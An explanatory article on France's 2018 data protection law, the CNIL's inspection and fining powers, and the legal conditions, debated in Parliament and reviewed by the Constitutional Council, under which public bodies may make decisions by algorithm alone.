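# France's 2018 data protection reform and its rules on automated decisions

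## The June 2018 law and the new powers of the CNIL

France's main data protection statute, dated 6 January 1978, is known as the Loi Informatique et Libertés (the 1978 Act). It set up the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), an independent authority that oversees how companies and public bodies handle personal data. On 20 June 2018, Law no. 2018-493 (the 2018 Act) adapted the 1978 Act to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had applied since 25 May. The 2018 Act strengthened the CNIL's inspection powers and let it impose far higher fines. It also allowed public bodies to make some decisions about individuals by computer alone, which French law had largely forbidden since 1978.

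### The 1978 rules and the GDPR

Under the original article 2, no court ruling that involved an assessment of human behaviour could be based even partly on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. An administrative or private decision involving such an assessment could use such a profile, as long as it was not the only ground. The word that set this limit, *seul* ("sole"), was already in the text that the Senate passed at first reading in the 1977–1978 session.

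Article 3 added a right for people to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. They could therefore ask how the machine had produced the result, as well as what their file contained.

Article 22 of the GDPR is broader, since it applies whether or not anyone's behaviour is at issue. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as the loss of a benefit would. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and sets suitable safeguards. When the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view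 and contest the outcome. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health, religion or ethnic origin, require safeguards and either explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law. France relied on the exception for national law when it allowed its administrations to make automated decisions.

The GDPR, as an EU regulation, applied directly in France, but France still needed a statute to make the choices that the GDPR leaves to each country, including the age at which a child can consent alone to an online service (France chose 15) and the national exceptions under article 22. France also had to name the CNIL as its supervisory authority, remove old rules that were incompatible with the GDPR, and transpose a companion directive on police and criminal justice data, which did not apply directly.

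### A law that arrived late

The government chose the accelerated procedure, which cuts the number of readings before a joint committee of both houses seeks a compromise. This helped little, as the successive versions of the *Projet de loi relatif à la protection des données personnelles* (2018) show. The Senate amended the Assembly's text on 21 March 2018. The joint committee failed to agree, and by 10 April the National Assembly's law committee had a text ready for a new reading. The Assembly passed its version on 12 April, and the Senate amended it again a week later. Their disagreements included automated decisions by public bodies. On 14 May the National Assembly used its constitutional right to the last word and adopted the bill.

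Two days later, a group of senators referred the law to the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether French statutes comply with the Constitution. The GDPR took effect while its French companion law was still under review. The Council ruled on 12 June, and the President promulgated the law on 20 June.

The amended 1978 Act was hard to read because readers had to consult it alongside the GDPR. Parliament had anticipated this and, in article 32 of the 2018 Act, authorised the government to rewrite the whole 1978 Act by ordinance, a text with which the government legislates on Parliament's authority. The ordinance of 12 December 2018 rewrote the Act with effect from 1 June 2019 and renumbered nearly all its articles. The provision on automated decisions moved from article 10 to article 47, and the list of sanctions from article 45 to article 20. In June 2018 article 47 covered sanction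 procedure, so the meaning of a citation of "article 47" depends on its date.

### From permission to checks after the fact

Before the reform, controllers (the people or bodies that decide why and how to process personal data) often had to declare ordinary files to the CNIL in advance and request its authorisation for riskier ones. The text the National Assembly adopted repeals articles 23 to 25 of the 1978 Act, which contained most of that system, and removes receiving declarations from the CNIL's tasks. Controllers now assess their own risks, carry out a formal impact assessment where the risk is high, and must be able to prove compliance if the CNIL asks.

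Some prior controls survived, mostly where the State or very intimate data are involved:

- Use of the national identification number (the one on every French social security card) still needs a decree that sets out who may use it and for what. The government must first obtain a reasoned, published opinion from the CNIL and consult the Council of State, France's highest administrative court. Official statistics, research and online public services fall outside this rule, though statisticians and researchers must first replace the number with a coded one.
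- The State needs a decree of the same kind to process genetic data, or biometric data for checking identity, when it acts as a public authority.
- Sensitive data that the State wants to process in the public interest can also require authorisation by decree.
- Health data kept their own chapter, under which the CNIL itself still grants authorisations.

Everything else depends on guidance and inspection, and inspections are rare. According to the CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), 109,249 organisations had appointed a data protection officer by 2025, and the CNIL carried out 323 inspections that year. That is roughly one inspection for every 340 organisations, not counting controllers without such an officer. The old system required a great deal of paperwork, but it informed the CNIL about files before they were created.

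### What the CNIL can do

The CNIL's mildest instrument is guidance. It publishes guidelines, recommendations and reference frameworks (*référentiels*) that tell controllers how to comply and how to assess risk in advance. It also encourages codes of conduct and can certify people, products and procedures. It can go further with biometric, genetic and health data by issuing standard rules and prescribing extra technical measures, except when the State processes the data as a public authority. Some of this work concerns automated decisions. In 2024 the CNIL advised three public-service AI projects, including a personalised advice tool at the employment agency France Travail, and considered, among other questions, what counts as meaningful human intervention.

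The CNIL's inspectors may enter premises, demand and copy any document they need, question people, and access computer programs and the data in them, which matters a good deal when they are inspecting an algorithm. People can refuse them information only on grounds of lawyer-client privilege, the secrecy of journalists' sources or, within limits, medical secrecy. The 2018 Act also lets inspectors bring in outside experts and check online services under an assumed identity, as long as they do not incite anyone to commit an offence. They cannot inspect the courts' judicial work. Of the CNIL's 323 inspections in 2025, 165 were on site, 126 were online, 27 were by written questionnaire and 5 were through hearings at its offices.

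The law also lets the presidents of the two houses of Parliament, the relevant committees and the heads of parliamentary groups ask for the CNIL's opinion on a personal data bill put forward by a member of Parliament. The CNIL can now submit observations to any court hearing a data protection dispute, without being a party to the case.

Enforcement starts with the CNIL's president, who can issue a warning when a planned operation looks likely to break the law. In 2025 the president, Marie-Laure Denis, sent one to a university that planned to record video and sound of students during remote exams. If a breach has happened and the controller can still correct it, the president can serve a formal notice (*mise en demeure*) with a deadline, which may be as short as 24 hours in cases of extreme urgency. The CNIL's bureau may publish the notice if the president asks.

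Sanctions proper are the job of the restricted committee, a separate body within the CNIL with five members and its own chair. It acts on cases referred by the president, after hearing the other side. It can issue a reprimand, order compliance with a penalty of up to €100,000 per day of delay, restrict or ban the processing, withdraw a certification, suspend data transfers abroad, or impose a fine. In an emergency it can halt processing for up to three months.

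### Fines, and the State's exemption

Before the reform, the CNIL could fine a controller at most €3 million, a ceiling set in 2016. The new limit is €10 million or, for a company, 2% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. For more serious breaches, the limit is €20 million or 4%. These include breaches of the individual rights in articles 12 to 22 of the GDPR, so the higher limit applies to the rule on automated decisions. In both cases, the percentage exceeds the fixed sum only for companies with a turnover above €500 million.

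Uber's turnover in 2025 was €44.5 billion, according to Sayssa (2026), in *[GDPR] Record fine*, so a maximum fine of 4% would be €1.78 billion, nearly 600 times the old French maximum. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, which was responsible because Uber has its main establishment in the Netherlands, fined the company €824,990,000, or about 1.85% of turnover. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings without any human taking part in the decision. The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a civil liberties association, brought a collective complaint to the CNIL for more than 170 drivers.

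A ministry would face no fine or daily penalty for the same conduct. In the text that the National Assembly adopted, the clause on fines makes an exception for cases "où le traitement est mis en œuvre par l'État" (where the State carries out the processing), and the clause on daily penalties contains a matching one. The GDPR allows this because it lets each country decide whether its public authorities should face fines. The exception also makes some sense because the CNIL's fines go into the State budget, so the State would be paying itself.

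If a ministry issues decisions using an algorithm that breaks the rules, the CNIL can warn it, serve notice on it, reprimand it publicly and order it to comply, but cannot back the order with a daily penalty. It can then restrict or ban the processing. An authority might understandably hesitate to ban a system that calculates millions of people's taxes, yet there are few sanctions between a public reprimand and a shutdown. For State security, defence and the State's criminal justice files, the restricted committee cannot impose a ban. In urgent cases it can inform the Prime Minister, who has fifteen days to report back on what the government has done.

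Under the law, only the State is exempt from CNIL fines, so the CNIL can fine municipalities and other public bodies with their own legal personality.

### The senators' objections

Bruno Retailleau and the other senators who referred the law to the Constitutional Council challenged several of these powers. The Council rejected all of these challenges in paragraphs 13 to 40 of its *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018*, though some of its rulings resolve more than others.

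The senators questioned the restricted committee's impartiality because it deliberates in the presence of CNIL staff who answer to the president, who also brings cases before it. The Council replied that only the staff who run the session may attend, and that their place in the hierarchy does not make the committee partial. The senators also wanted a stricter separation between the members who judge cases and the rest of the CNIL. The Council did not rule on the merits of this argument because the challenged article left the existing rules on that separation unchanged.

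They also argued that a published formal notice is a punishment, and that the same person both investigates and imposes it. The Council held that a notice is meant to make its recipient comply, that ignoring it has no consequence in itself, and that publishing it does not turn it into a punishment. This is the least persuasive of the Council's answers. The president can take the same breach to the restricted committee, and a company that the CNIL has publicly accused of breaking the law will feel punished even if the notice is not legally a punishment.

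The senators also objected to cumulative penalties, since a controller could receive a warning or a notice and then a fine for the same conduct. This objection failed because the Council did not consider warnings and notices to be punishments, which left the fine as the only punishment. The reasoning is stronger for warnings, which by definition come before any breach. The senators added that the law threatened equality before the law because it gave no criteria for combining the measures, but the Council found that it treated nobody differently.

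Their last argument on sanctions was that a ceiling of €20 million or 4% of turnover called for stronger procedural guarantees than a lower one. The Council answered that the requirement of impartiality does not vary with the size of the fine, which implies that small fines require an impartial judge too. The debate over procedure continues. In its review of 2025, the law firm Hogan Lovells reports much discussion of the right to remain silent before the CNIL.

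The separation of powers argument concerned the CNIL's inspections, from which the law exempts courts in their judicial work but not constitutional authorities such as the presidency and the two houses of Parliament. The Council noted that the CNIL can inspect only within the limits of the GDPR and the 1978 Act, and that its inspections could not in any event call into question the regular functioning of those authorities. That reads as both a finding about the CNIL and an instruction to it. The senators' objection to Parliament's new right to seek opinions was narrower. They argued that the law did not specify the stage at which Parliament could use it, a deadline or a rule on publication. The Council ruled that such details did not have to be set by statute.

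### Sanctions since 2022

In 2022 France added a simplified procedure for cases that present no particular difficulty. The chair of the restricted committee, or a member the chair picks, decides alone, and the fine cannot exceed €20,000. Sanctions rose from 21 in 2022 to 42 in 2023 and 87 in 2024, according to the CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2025). In 2025 there were 83, of which 67 came through the simplified procedure. The procedure probably accounts for most of the growth since 2022.

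The CNIL's fines rose from €55,212,400 in 2024 to €486,839,500 in 2025. Two cookie cases, both decided on 1 September, account for nearly all of the 2025 total: €325 million against Google and €150 million against Shein. All the other fines together came to less than €12 million. Maximum fines in all 67 simplified cases would have totalled €1.34 million. The CNIL also served 143 formal notices that year.

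Cookies, the filming of employees and poor data security were the main grounds for CNIL sanctions in 2025, and automated decisions were not among them. In October 2026, the CNIL fined two Fnac Darty companies €7 million, again over cookies (CNIL, 2026).

The courts rarely overturn the CNIL's decisions. In 2025, the Council of State issued 80 rulings on them and sided with the CNIL in 97.5%. However, most of the 89 actions that year came from people whose complaints the CNIL had closed, and only 11 challenged a sanction, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the court upholds fines.

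The CNIL, which has a budget of €30.2 million and a staff of 303, is also gaining responsibilities. In 2025 it became one of France's fundamental rights authorities under the EU AI Act, and the government also wants it to supervise many high-risk AI systems, in areas such as employment and migration. According to *EU AI Act Implementation*, this supervisory role still needed Parliament's approval in May 2026, after the government had introduced a bill meant to settle it without the relevant provisions.

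## When a public body may decide by computer alone

Article 47 of the 1978 Act contains the French rules on automated decisions. It restricts what courts may do with automated assessments of people, bans decisions made by computer alone, and lists exceptions to the ban. The widest exception is for public bodies. The government and the Senate fought over it in the spring of 2018, and both shaped its final conditions.

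### Courts, police and the general ban

The article first bars courts, without exception, from basing a decision that involves assessing someone's behaviour on automated processing designed to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. A judge therefore cannot base a sentence on a program's estimate of how likely the defendant is to reoffend. The ban does not cover a program that calculates the interest on a debt, because such a program does not evaluate anyone's personality.

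Everyone else is under a general ban on basing a decision solely on automated processing of personal data if the decision has legal effects for a person or significantly affects them. Such processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their health or reliability.

Much depends on the word "solely". The Groupe de travail « Article 29 », which brought together the EU's data protection authorities before the GDPR applied, used an online loan application to explain the word in its *Lignes directrices relatives à la prise de décision individuelle automatisée* (2017). The decision is solely automated if an algorithm makes it and the applicant automatically receives the answer, with no meaningful assessment by a person beforehand. It is not solely automated if a bank employee decides with the help of a computer-generated profile.

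The EU Court of Justice has since taken a broader view, according to *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024) by the Défenseur des droits, the independent authority that defends the rights of people who use public services. In a case about a German credit-scoring company, the Court held that the score itself is a decision if it plays a determining role in whether a bank lends. The ban can therefore apply even when a human is involved at the end of the process.

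Police and criminal justice data have their own chapter in the 1978 Act, with a stricter rule (article 70-9 in the 2018 numbering). The ban on court decisions is the same. For other decisions, the police cannot rely on any of the exceptions in article 47. The chapter also prohibits profiling that discriminates against people on the basis of sensitive data. But the ban on other decisions is narrower in one respect, because it covers only processing meant to predict or evaluate personal aspects of someone. A speeding fine based only on a camera reading would probably fall outside it.

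### Contracts and consent

The first exceptions to the general ban come from the GDPR. They cover decisions based on a contract or on explicit consent, and the GDPR's safeguards apply to them.

France added the condition that, if the person asks, the controller must disclose the rules that define the processing and the main features of how it applied them. An online lender that automatically rejects an applicant must therefore explain its rules if the applicant asks. It can withhold secrets protected by law, which may be much of what the applicant would like to see.

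### The exception for public bodies

Public bodies have an exception of their own, for individual administrative decisions. An invented case makes its conditions easier to follow.

Suppose a local benefits office pays a tenant, Claire, €240 a month towards her rent. The rules reduce the benefit by 40 cents for every euro of monthly income above €1,200. In March, Claire's employer reports wages of €1,350. Overnight, a program cuts her benefit by €60 to €180 and sends her a letter, without any official looking at the file.

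The letter must tell Claire that the decision was based on an algorithm. Article L. 311-3-1 of the Administrative Code, which governs dealings between public bodies and the public, has required this explicit notice since a law of October 2016. The Premier ministre's *Décret no 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017) requires the notice to state the algorithm's purpose and Claire's right to obtain its rules. The notice must also explain how to request them and how to turn to the commission d'accès aux documents administratifs, which deals with disputes over access to official documents. Since 1 July 2020, two years after the rest of the provision came into force, a decision without the notice has been void.

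Claire can then ask how the program arrived at €180. The decree requires the office to disclose four things, in a form that Claire can understand:

- how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision (here, the program decided alone);
- the data it processed and where they came from (wages of €1,350, reported by the employer);
- the parameters and, where relevant, their weighting, as applied to Claire's situation (the €1,200 threshold and the 40% rate);
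- the operations the program carried out (it subtracted €1,200 from €1,350, took 40% of the result and deducted that from €240).

Here too the office can withhold legally protected secrets. If it does not reply within a month, its silence counts as a refusal. Public bodies have had to give people this information since September 2017, when the decree took effect. They must do so even when the algorithm only helps an official to decide. In 2018 Parliament made compliance with article L. 311-3-1 a condition for making decisions without an official.

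A public body may not use sensitive data in a decision made by computer alone. If Claire received a disability supplement and the program used that information, it would be processing health data, so an official would have to make the decision.

The office must also meet the control requirement, which means understanding the program, and any changes to it, well enough to explain to Claire in detail how it handled her case. If a software supplier changed how the program counts overtime without anyone at the office knowing, the office could no longer explain the €60 cut and could not lawfully leave such decisions to the program. This duty applies even if no claimant asks for an explanation.

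Finally, Claire may object, perhaps because €150 of the reported wages was really a refund of travel expenses. If she asks the office to reconsider (an administrative appeal), a person must be involved in the answer. This is the only point at which the law guarantees her a human decision, and it depends on her noticing the mistake and complaining.

Under article L. 312-1-3 of the Administrative Code, public bodies with more than fifty staff must also publish online the rules of the main algorithms on which they base individual decisions, even if nobody requests them. Claire should be able to find the threshold and the rate on the office's website. Forteza's *Amendement N° CL235* (2018), the source of much of the exception's wording, lists this duty among its guarantees in an explanatory note. But article 47 does not refer to L. 312-1-3, so an office that fails to publish its rules breaks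 the Code but seems to keep the right to automate.

### What the government and the Senate wanted

In its impact assessment for the bill, quoted by the Défenseur des droits, the government argued that human intervention does not always seem necessary to protect people's rights, and gave the calculation of income tax as an example. Administrations increasingly use algorithms for high-volume decisions that are precisely regulated and needed quickly. When the rules allow only one correct answer, having an official repeat the calculation causes delay and may introduce an error.

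Automation can have benefits besides saving time. The Défenseur des droits points out that an administration that automates has to write down its criteria, which can make decisions easier to trace. Officials are also not always neutral, and places in public nurseries were sometimes allocated by opaque methods before algorithms were used.

The impact assessment's other example, the fight against fraud, is weaker because detecting fraud often involves estimating who is likely to have cheated, which no regulation can determine in advance.

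Sophie Joissains, rapporteur of the Senate's law committee, accepted that algorithms were useful but saw three dangers. A program may ignore circumstances that deserve attention because nobody programmed it to consider them. A system that learns its own criteria may produce decisions that nobody can account for. An administration may also write new rules into the code without following the procedures for making regulations.

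*Amendement N° COM-60* (Joissains, 2018) gives a real example of the last of these. Admission post-bac, the platform that then handled university applications, had ranked applicants for some degree courses by criteria with a weak legal basis. No regulation set out the criteria, and the administration did not publish them. Joissains accused the administration of using the machine's complexity and reputation for never being wrong to hide its own choices.

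The committee adopted Joissains's solution in March 2018. It allowed a public body to fully automate a decision only if the program strictly applied legal rules to facts that had been established and legally classified by other means.

Claire's case would pass this test, because the employer reported the wages and the program only calculated the benefit. If the program had instead compared addresses and bank details, inferred that Claire was living with a partner, and cut the benefit for that reason, it would have established a fact and classified it in law. The Senate's test would then have required an official. Article 47 as it stands does not rule out such an automated decision, as long as the office can explain what the program did and meets the other conditions.

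Income tax would mostly have passed the Senate's test too, so the government's best example does little to justify the broader exception it wanted. The difficulty of separating facts from rules in practice is a better objection to the test. Whether a payment counts as "income" is already a question of legal classification, and a strict reading could have required officials to handle a great many routine files again.

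### What each side won

The National Assembly had the final vote and dropped the Senate's test. It also dropped a Senate clause that would have exempted acts carried out under a public body's powers of inspection or investigation from the general ban. On that point the Senate's text was less strict than the Assembly's and would have left more room for automated fraud control.

The Senate was not always stricter than the Assembly on transparency. In April 2018 Paula Forteza, rapporteur of the Assembly's law committee, had a Senate provision removed. According to Forteza's *Amendement N° CL81* (2018), the provision would have replaced the explanation owed to each person on request with general information about changes to the rules.

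The bill already required public bodies to keep control of their algorithms, but it did not say what control meant. In January, Forteza's *Amendement N° CL237* (2018) tied it to the ability to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm had handled their case. The stated aim was to stop administrations from automating decisions with algorithms they could not explain, such as deep learning, in which a program builds its own model from large amounts of data. The final Act keeps the wording on explanation but does not mention deep learning. Whether a system is allowed depends on whether the public body can explain its results.

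This addresses Joissains's worry about opaque systems reasonably well. It does less about the first danger, since a program can be fully explainable and still fail to account for a decisive circumstance.

The two houses also disagreed about courts. The Senate wanted to ban any court decision based on profiling. Forteza's *Amendement N° CL104* (2018) restored the Assembly's wording in the chapter on criminal justice, on the grounds that a ban on all automated processing protects people better than a ban on profiling. But the Assembly's text covers only processing that evaluates personality, and only court decisions that assess behaviour. The Senate's version had neither limit, so it was arguably more protective.

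The Senate did win several points. Joissains's amendment extended the general ban to decisions that significantly affect people without having legal effects, and to all automated processing, not just profiling. The final Act includes both extensions. The amendment also contained the rule against fully automated answers to administrative appeals, in the same words as the final Act. Forteza's January list of guarantees had included only the ordinary right to appeal.

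Unlike either house, left-wing deputies Bernalicis, Autain and colleagues (2018) proposed, in *Amendement N° CL45*, a trial of up to three years in which citizens would join the CNIL in checking ministries' algorithms for fairness and discrimination. They never moved the amendment in committee.

The Senate's most concrete gain was the rule that a decision without the explicit notice is void, though the final rule was much narrower than the original amendment. Joissains had noted that the 2016 law required the notice, and wanted to give administrations a reason to comply. The amendment therefore added the penalty to article L. 311-3-1 of the Administrative Code, which covers every individual decision based on an algorithm, including those in which an official takes part.

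The final Act put the penalty in the 1978 Act instead, inside the exception for solely automated decisions, and delayed it until July 2020. The official guide on data.gouv.fr, *Fiche pratique : l'obligation de mention explicite*, treats even an Excel spreadsheet or a paper scoring grid as an algorithm, so the duty to give notice is very broad. But according to the guide, the automatic penalty applies only when no human took part in the decision.

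If an official at Claire's office had reviewed the program's figure before approving it, the letter would still have needed the notice, but leaving it out would not have made the decision void under article 47. In a case against the city of Lyon, for example, the Tribunal du stationnement payant upheld a parking charge despite a missing notice. An administration can therefore avoid having its decisions voided over a missing notice by adding a human reviewer, but this helps claimants only if the reviewer actually checks the decisions.

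### How much the bar on sensitive data excludes

The GDPR allowed France to permit some automated decisions based on sensitive data. France instead banned public bodies from making any such decisions, so how much they may decide by computer alone depends on which data count as sensitive.

The EU Court of Justice has tended to define sensitive data broadly in recent rulings, including data that reveal sensitive information only indirectly. The Défenseur des droits warns that these rulings could restrict which decisions French administrations may automate and could change the status of data revealing a disability.

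A partner's name in Claire's file may reveal sexual orientation, and a tax return that claims relief for a disability or for union dues discloses health or union membership. On a broad reading, an official would have to be involved in some households' income tax decisions, even though income tax is the government's model case.

The broad reading has some basis in what Parliament had in mind. In January 2018 Forteza described the bar as covering data that show a person's ethnic origin or opinions "directly or indirectly". So the Court's approach probably narrows the exception. The CNIL must first decide by how much, under the supervision of the Council of State. They might treat a program that merely stores a partner's name differently from one that uses it in a calculation. Administrations could adapt by removing some data from the program or sending the affected files to an official.

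Even a broad definition of sensitive data leaves a gap, because it omits some characteristics that discrimination law protects, such as sex, family situation and economic vulnerability. The Défenseur des droits describes an algorithm from 2019 that Austria's employment agency used to score jobseekers' chances of finding work. It marked people down for being women, disabled or over 30, and it marked women, though not men, down for having children. If a French agency let such a program decide alone, article 47's bar on sensitive data would stop it from using disability but not sex, age or parenthood. A claimant would have to rely on discrimination law to challenge the use of those characteristics.

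### The proposal to rewrite GDPR article 22

The EU rule behind article 47, GDPR article 22, may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new version of it in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The new version would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of cases in which such decisions are allowed. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

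The change would matter more to French companies than to French administrations. The Commission's list still included decisions authorised by national law, the basis of the exception for public bodies, and France could still keep its conditions.

The proposal soon met resistance from the member states. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that the restructuring of article 22 appeared to have been dropped from an early compromise text in the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate. The Council announced its agreed position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* lists the main changes to the GDPR in that position, and automated decisions are not among them. This is consistent with EDRi's account but does not prove that the governments left article 22 completely unchanged.

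The Council and the European Parliament cannot start negotiating until Parliament has its own position, and it had none when the Council announced its agreement. *Ranking*, by the privacy organisation noyb, covers more than 1,000 amendments that members have tabled on data protection and online privacy. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament paused its work after a split within its largest group, the centre-right EPP. For now, article 22 applies in its original form.

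## The Constitutional Council's ruling on algorithms

The Senate lost the vote on automated decisions, but the Constitution lets sixty senators refer a law to the Constitutional Council before the President promulgates it, and more than sixty did so on 16 May 2018. A Senate report had already called the removal of several safeguards on algorithms unjustified. On 12 June, the Council upheld the exception for public bodies but concluded that they may not base a decision solely on a program if its workings are secret or if it can change its own rules without oversight.

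### How the Council reviews a law based on EU rules

Article 88-1 of the Constitution concerns France's membership of the EU. The Constitutional Council infers from it that when Parliament adapts French law to an EU regulation, it has a constitutional duty to respect that regulation, just as it must transpose directives. But the Council enforces this duty only within limits.

The Council does not check a French provision against the Constitution if it merely draws the necessary consequences of the EU text, because that would in effect mean reviewing the EU rule itself. The exception is a provision that conflicts with a rule or principle inherent in France's constitutional identity. The Council must also rule before promulgation, within a month at most, which leaves no time to ask the EU Court of Justice what a regulation means. It therefore strikes down a provision for conflicting with the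 regulation only if the two are manifestly incompatible. Other French courts can examine less obvious conflicts later and refer questions to the EU Court.

The rule on children's consent shows how lenient this test is. For a child under 15, French law requires the consent of both the child and a parent. The senators argued that the GDPR requires only the parent's. But the GDPR refers to consent "given or authorised" by the parent, and when a parent authorises consent, the child is the one who gives it. The Council found no manifest incompatibility.

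Under the GDPR, France could choose whether to allow automated administrative decisions, so the Constitutional Council reviewed that choice against the Constitution in the ordinary way.

### The words it struck out

The senators won on one point, which did not concern algorithms. Article 13 of the 2018 Act set out who may process data on criminal convictions and offences for purposes other than policing and criminal justice. It allowed such processing "sous le contrôle de l'autorité publique" (under the control of public authority), a phrase Parliament had copied from the GDPR without specifying who could act under that control or for what purposes. The Council struck out the phrase, holding that such files could be so large, and the information in them so delicate, that Parliament had to settle both points itself.

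The Council upheld the article's other additions. Private bodies that work with the justice system, such as victim support associations, may keep such files if a decree lists their category. Victims and accused people who are preparing a court case may also keep them.

The Council also rejected the claim that the whole law was unintelligible when read alongside the GDPR. In doing so, it noted that the GDPR does not apply in New Caledonia, French Polynesia, Wallis and Futuna or the French Southern and Antarctic Lands, where the 1978 Act would remain in force in its old version. The new freedom to automate therefore did not initially extend to those territories.

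### The case against automated decisions

The senators turned objections much like Joissains's into constitutional arguments. They argued that an administration that leaves decisions to a program gives up its power to judge individual cases, and that with a self-learning program it may not know which rules it has applied.

They also relied on article 21 of the Constitution, which gives the Prime Minister the power to make regulations. They argued that if a program sets its own rules, the administration has handed that power to software, with no guarantee that the rules in the code match the law. Regulations must also be public, they argued, and rules cannot be published if they cannot be determined in advance.

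Suppose the program at Claire's benefits office learned from past cases and began reducing benefits for incomes above €1,100 instead of €1,200. Her benefit would fall by another €40. No minister would have signed the change, and Claire could not have looked it up.

### The Council's answer

The Council explained its reasoning on algorithms in paragraphs 65 to 72 of the decision. It accepted that the Act lets an administration rely on an algorithm alone to make decisions that significantly affect people. But the program may assess a person's situation only by rules and criteria that the controller has defined in advance. The Act does not authorise an administration to make decisions without a legal basis or to apply any rules other than the law in force. The Council concluded that the power to make regulations had not been given up.

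Under this ruling, it would be unlawful for a program to lower Claire's threshold to €1,100, and a court could annul the result. But part of the senators' worry was practical, since somebody has to notice that the code differs from the law. The Council did not separately answer the argument about publication, though its insistence that rules be defined in advance answers part of it.

The Constitutional Council did not adopt the Senate's proposal to reserve full automation for the strict application of rules to established facts. It described the program itself as making the individual assessment. On this view, an administration can use an algorithm to judge a case as long as the safeguards are in place.

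The Council then reviewed those safeguards: the explicit notice and the right to an explanation, the administrative appeal that a program cannot decide alone, and the ban on using sensitive data. It added that a court hearing a challenge to the decision can require the administration to disclose the algorithm's characteristics. This gives claimants another way to get the information if the office refuses to explain. After considering the control requirement, the Council found the safeguards appropriate and declared the exception constitutional.

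The formal ruling at the end of the decision places no conditions on this approval. The limits on secret and self-revising algorithms appear only in the reasoning, each introduced by "il en résulte que" (it follows that). They should still bind administrations and courts, because the Council's reasoning is binding where it is necessary to the result, and the Council relied on these safeguards to uphold the exception.

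### Secret algorithms

Public bodies may withhold protected secrets when they explain an algorithm. However, the Council held that disclosure on request is a condition for deciding by computer alone, so an algorithm cannot be the sole basis of a decision if a protected secret prevents the administration from disclosing how the algorithm works. Without this limit, an administration could automate a decision and then refuse to explain it.

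The protected secrets include national defence, public security, the security of government computer systems, and the detection and prevention of offences. The last matters most for ordinary administration. If a benefits agency keeps its fraud-detection criteria secret so that claimants cannot evade them, it cannot let a program alone decide to cut off a benefit. The government had given fighting fraud as one of its examples of useful automation, but the ruling excludes much of that work from the exception.

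The Council's rule covers only decisions made by an algorithm alone, so an agency can still use a secret algorithm to choose which files its officials examine. How much the rule protects people therefore depends on how carefully the officials review those files.

### Programs that revise their own rules

The Council deduced from the control requirement that a public body may not base a decision solely on algorithms that can revise the rules they apply "sans le contrôle et la validation du responsable du traitement" (without the controller's control and validation).

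Some readers have taken this as a ban on machine learning. The Constitutional Council's *Commentaire, Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020), an official explanation of its later ruling on university admissions, states in a footnote that the control requirement excludes self-learning algorithms. Forteza had likewise intended the duty to explain to exclude deep learning. The Council's reference to criteria "defined in advance" by the controller also supports this reading, because in machine learning officials choose the examples and the goal, but the program determines how much weight each piece of information gets.

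The senators had complained of "self-learning" algorithms that could revise their own rules. The Council repeated their description of what these algorithms can do, but left out the term "self-learning" and added the words about control and validation. Its sentence therefore does not cover a program that stops learning before it is used, because such a program does not revise its rules.

Claire's office could train a machine-learning program on 50,000 past files, test it and freeze it in January, so that the same wages produce the same benefit in March and in November. It could instead let the program adjust itself every night to the latest decisions, but the Council's wording plainly forbids this if the program then decides alone. It could also have the program propose a new version each month, for officials to test before they put it into use. That seems lawful if the testing is real, but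 signing off on changes that nobody at the office understands would hardly count as validation.

The narrower reading is more convincing, since the broad one gives the words about validation almost no effect. But it helps administrations less than it seems to, because the office must still explain to Claire, in detail and in terms she can follow, how the frozen program treated her case. The office could do this if the program were a short decision tree, even one that a computer had derived from data, because an official can follow the branches from her wages to the result. If it were a large neural network, printing out its millions of numerical weights would not help Claire understand the result. The choice of reading therefore matters mainly for simple learned models, since the duty to explain is the greater obstacle for complex ones on either reading.

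### Parcoursup and the universities' ranking methods

The Council returned to algorithms in 2020, in a dispute over university admissions that had begun before the 2018 Act. From 2011 the platform Admission post-bac had placed students automatically. According to the Council's commentary, if an ordinary degree course had too many applicants, a national algorithm ranked them by education district, then by the order of their preferences, then by family situation, and broke ties by drawing lots. Universities had no control over the result.

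On 30 August 2017 the CNIL served a formal notice on the ministry. It found that full automation broke the 1978 Act, and that applicants who contested their placement learned nothing about how the algorithm worked.

A law of 8 March 2018 replaced the platform with Parcoursup and moved the ranking to the universities. For an oversubscribed course, a committee sets criteria within the institution's general framework, examines the applications and proposes answers to the head of the institution, who decides. The national platform then sends the offers. The platform's source code is public, but it reveals little about why one applicant ranked above another.

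Many of the committees use what critics call "local algorithms". The ministry supplies a spreadsheet that lets them weight school marks and teachers' assessments, and half of all courses used it in 2019. They must also enter a mark based on reading the file. Parcoursup's ethics and scientific committee considered "algorithm" the wrong word for a spreadsheet that puts files in order before people discuss them.

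The same law largely freed universities from the transparency rules of the Administrative Code. It deemed them to comply if they told applicants they could ask for the criteria used and the educational reasons for the decision. The government said it wanted to protect the secrecy of the committees' deliberations. The Senate deleted this exemption a few weeks later, during the debate on the data protection bill, but the Assembly restored it on 12 April 2018.

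The students' union UNEF asked universities for their ranking procedures and source code. A court in Guadeloupe ordered the University of the Antilles to hand them over, on the grounds that the exemption restricted only applicants and not third parties such as the union. In June 2019 the Council of State ruled instead that only applicants had a right to the information, and only about their own applications. UNEF was also challenging refusals by the universities of Réunion and Corsica, and in those cases it argued that the exemption was unconstitutional. In January 2020 the Council of State sent that question to the Constitutional Council.

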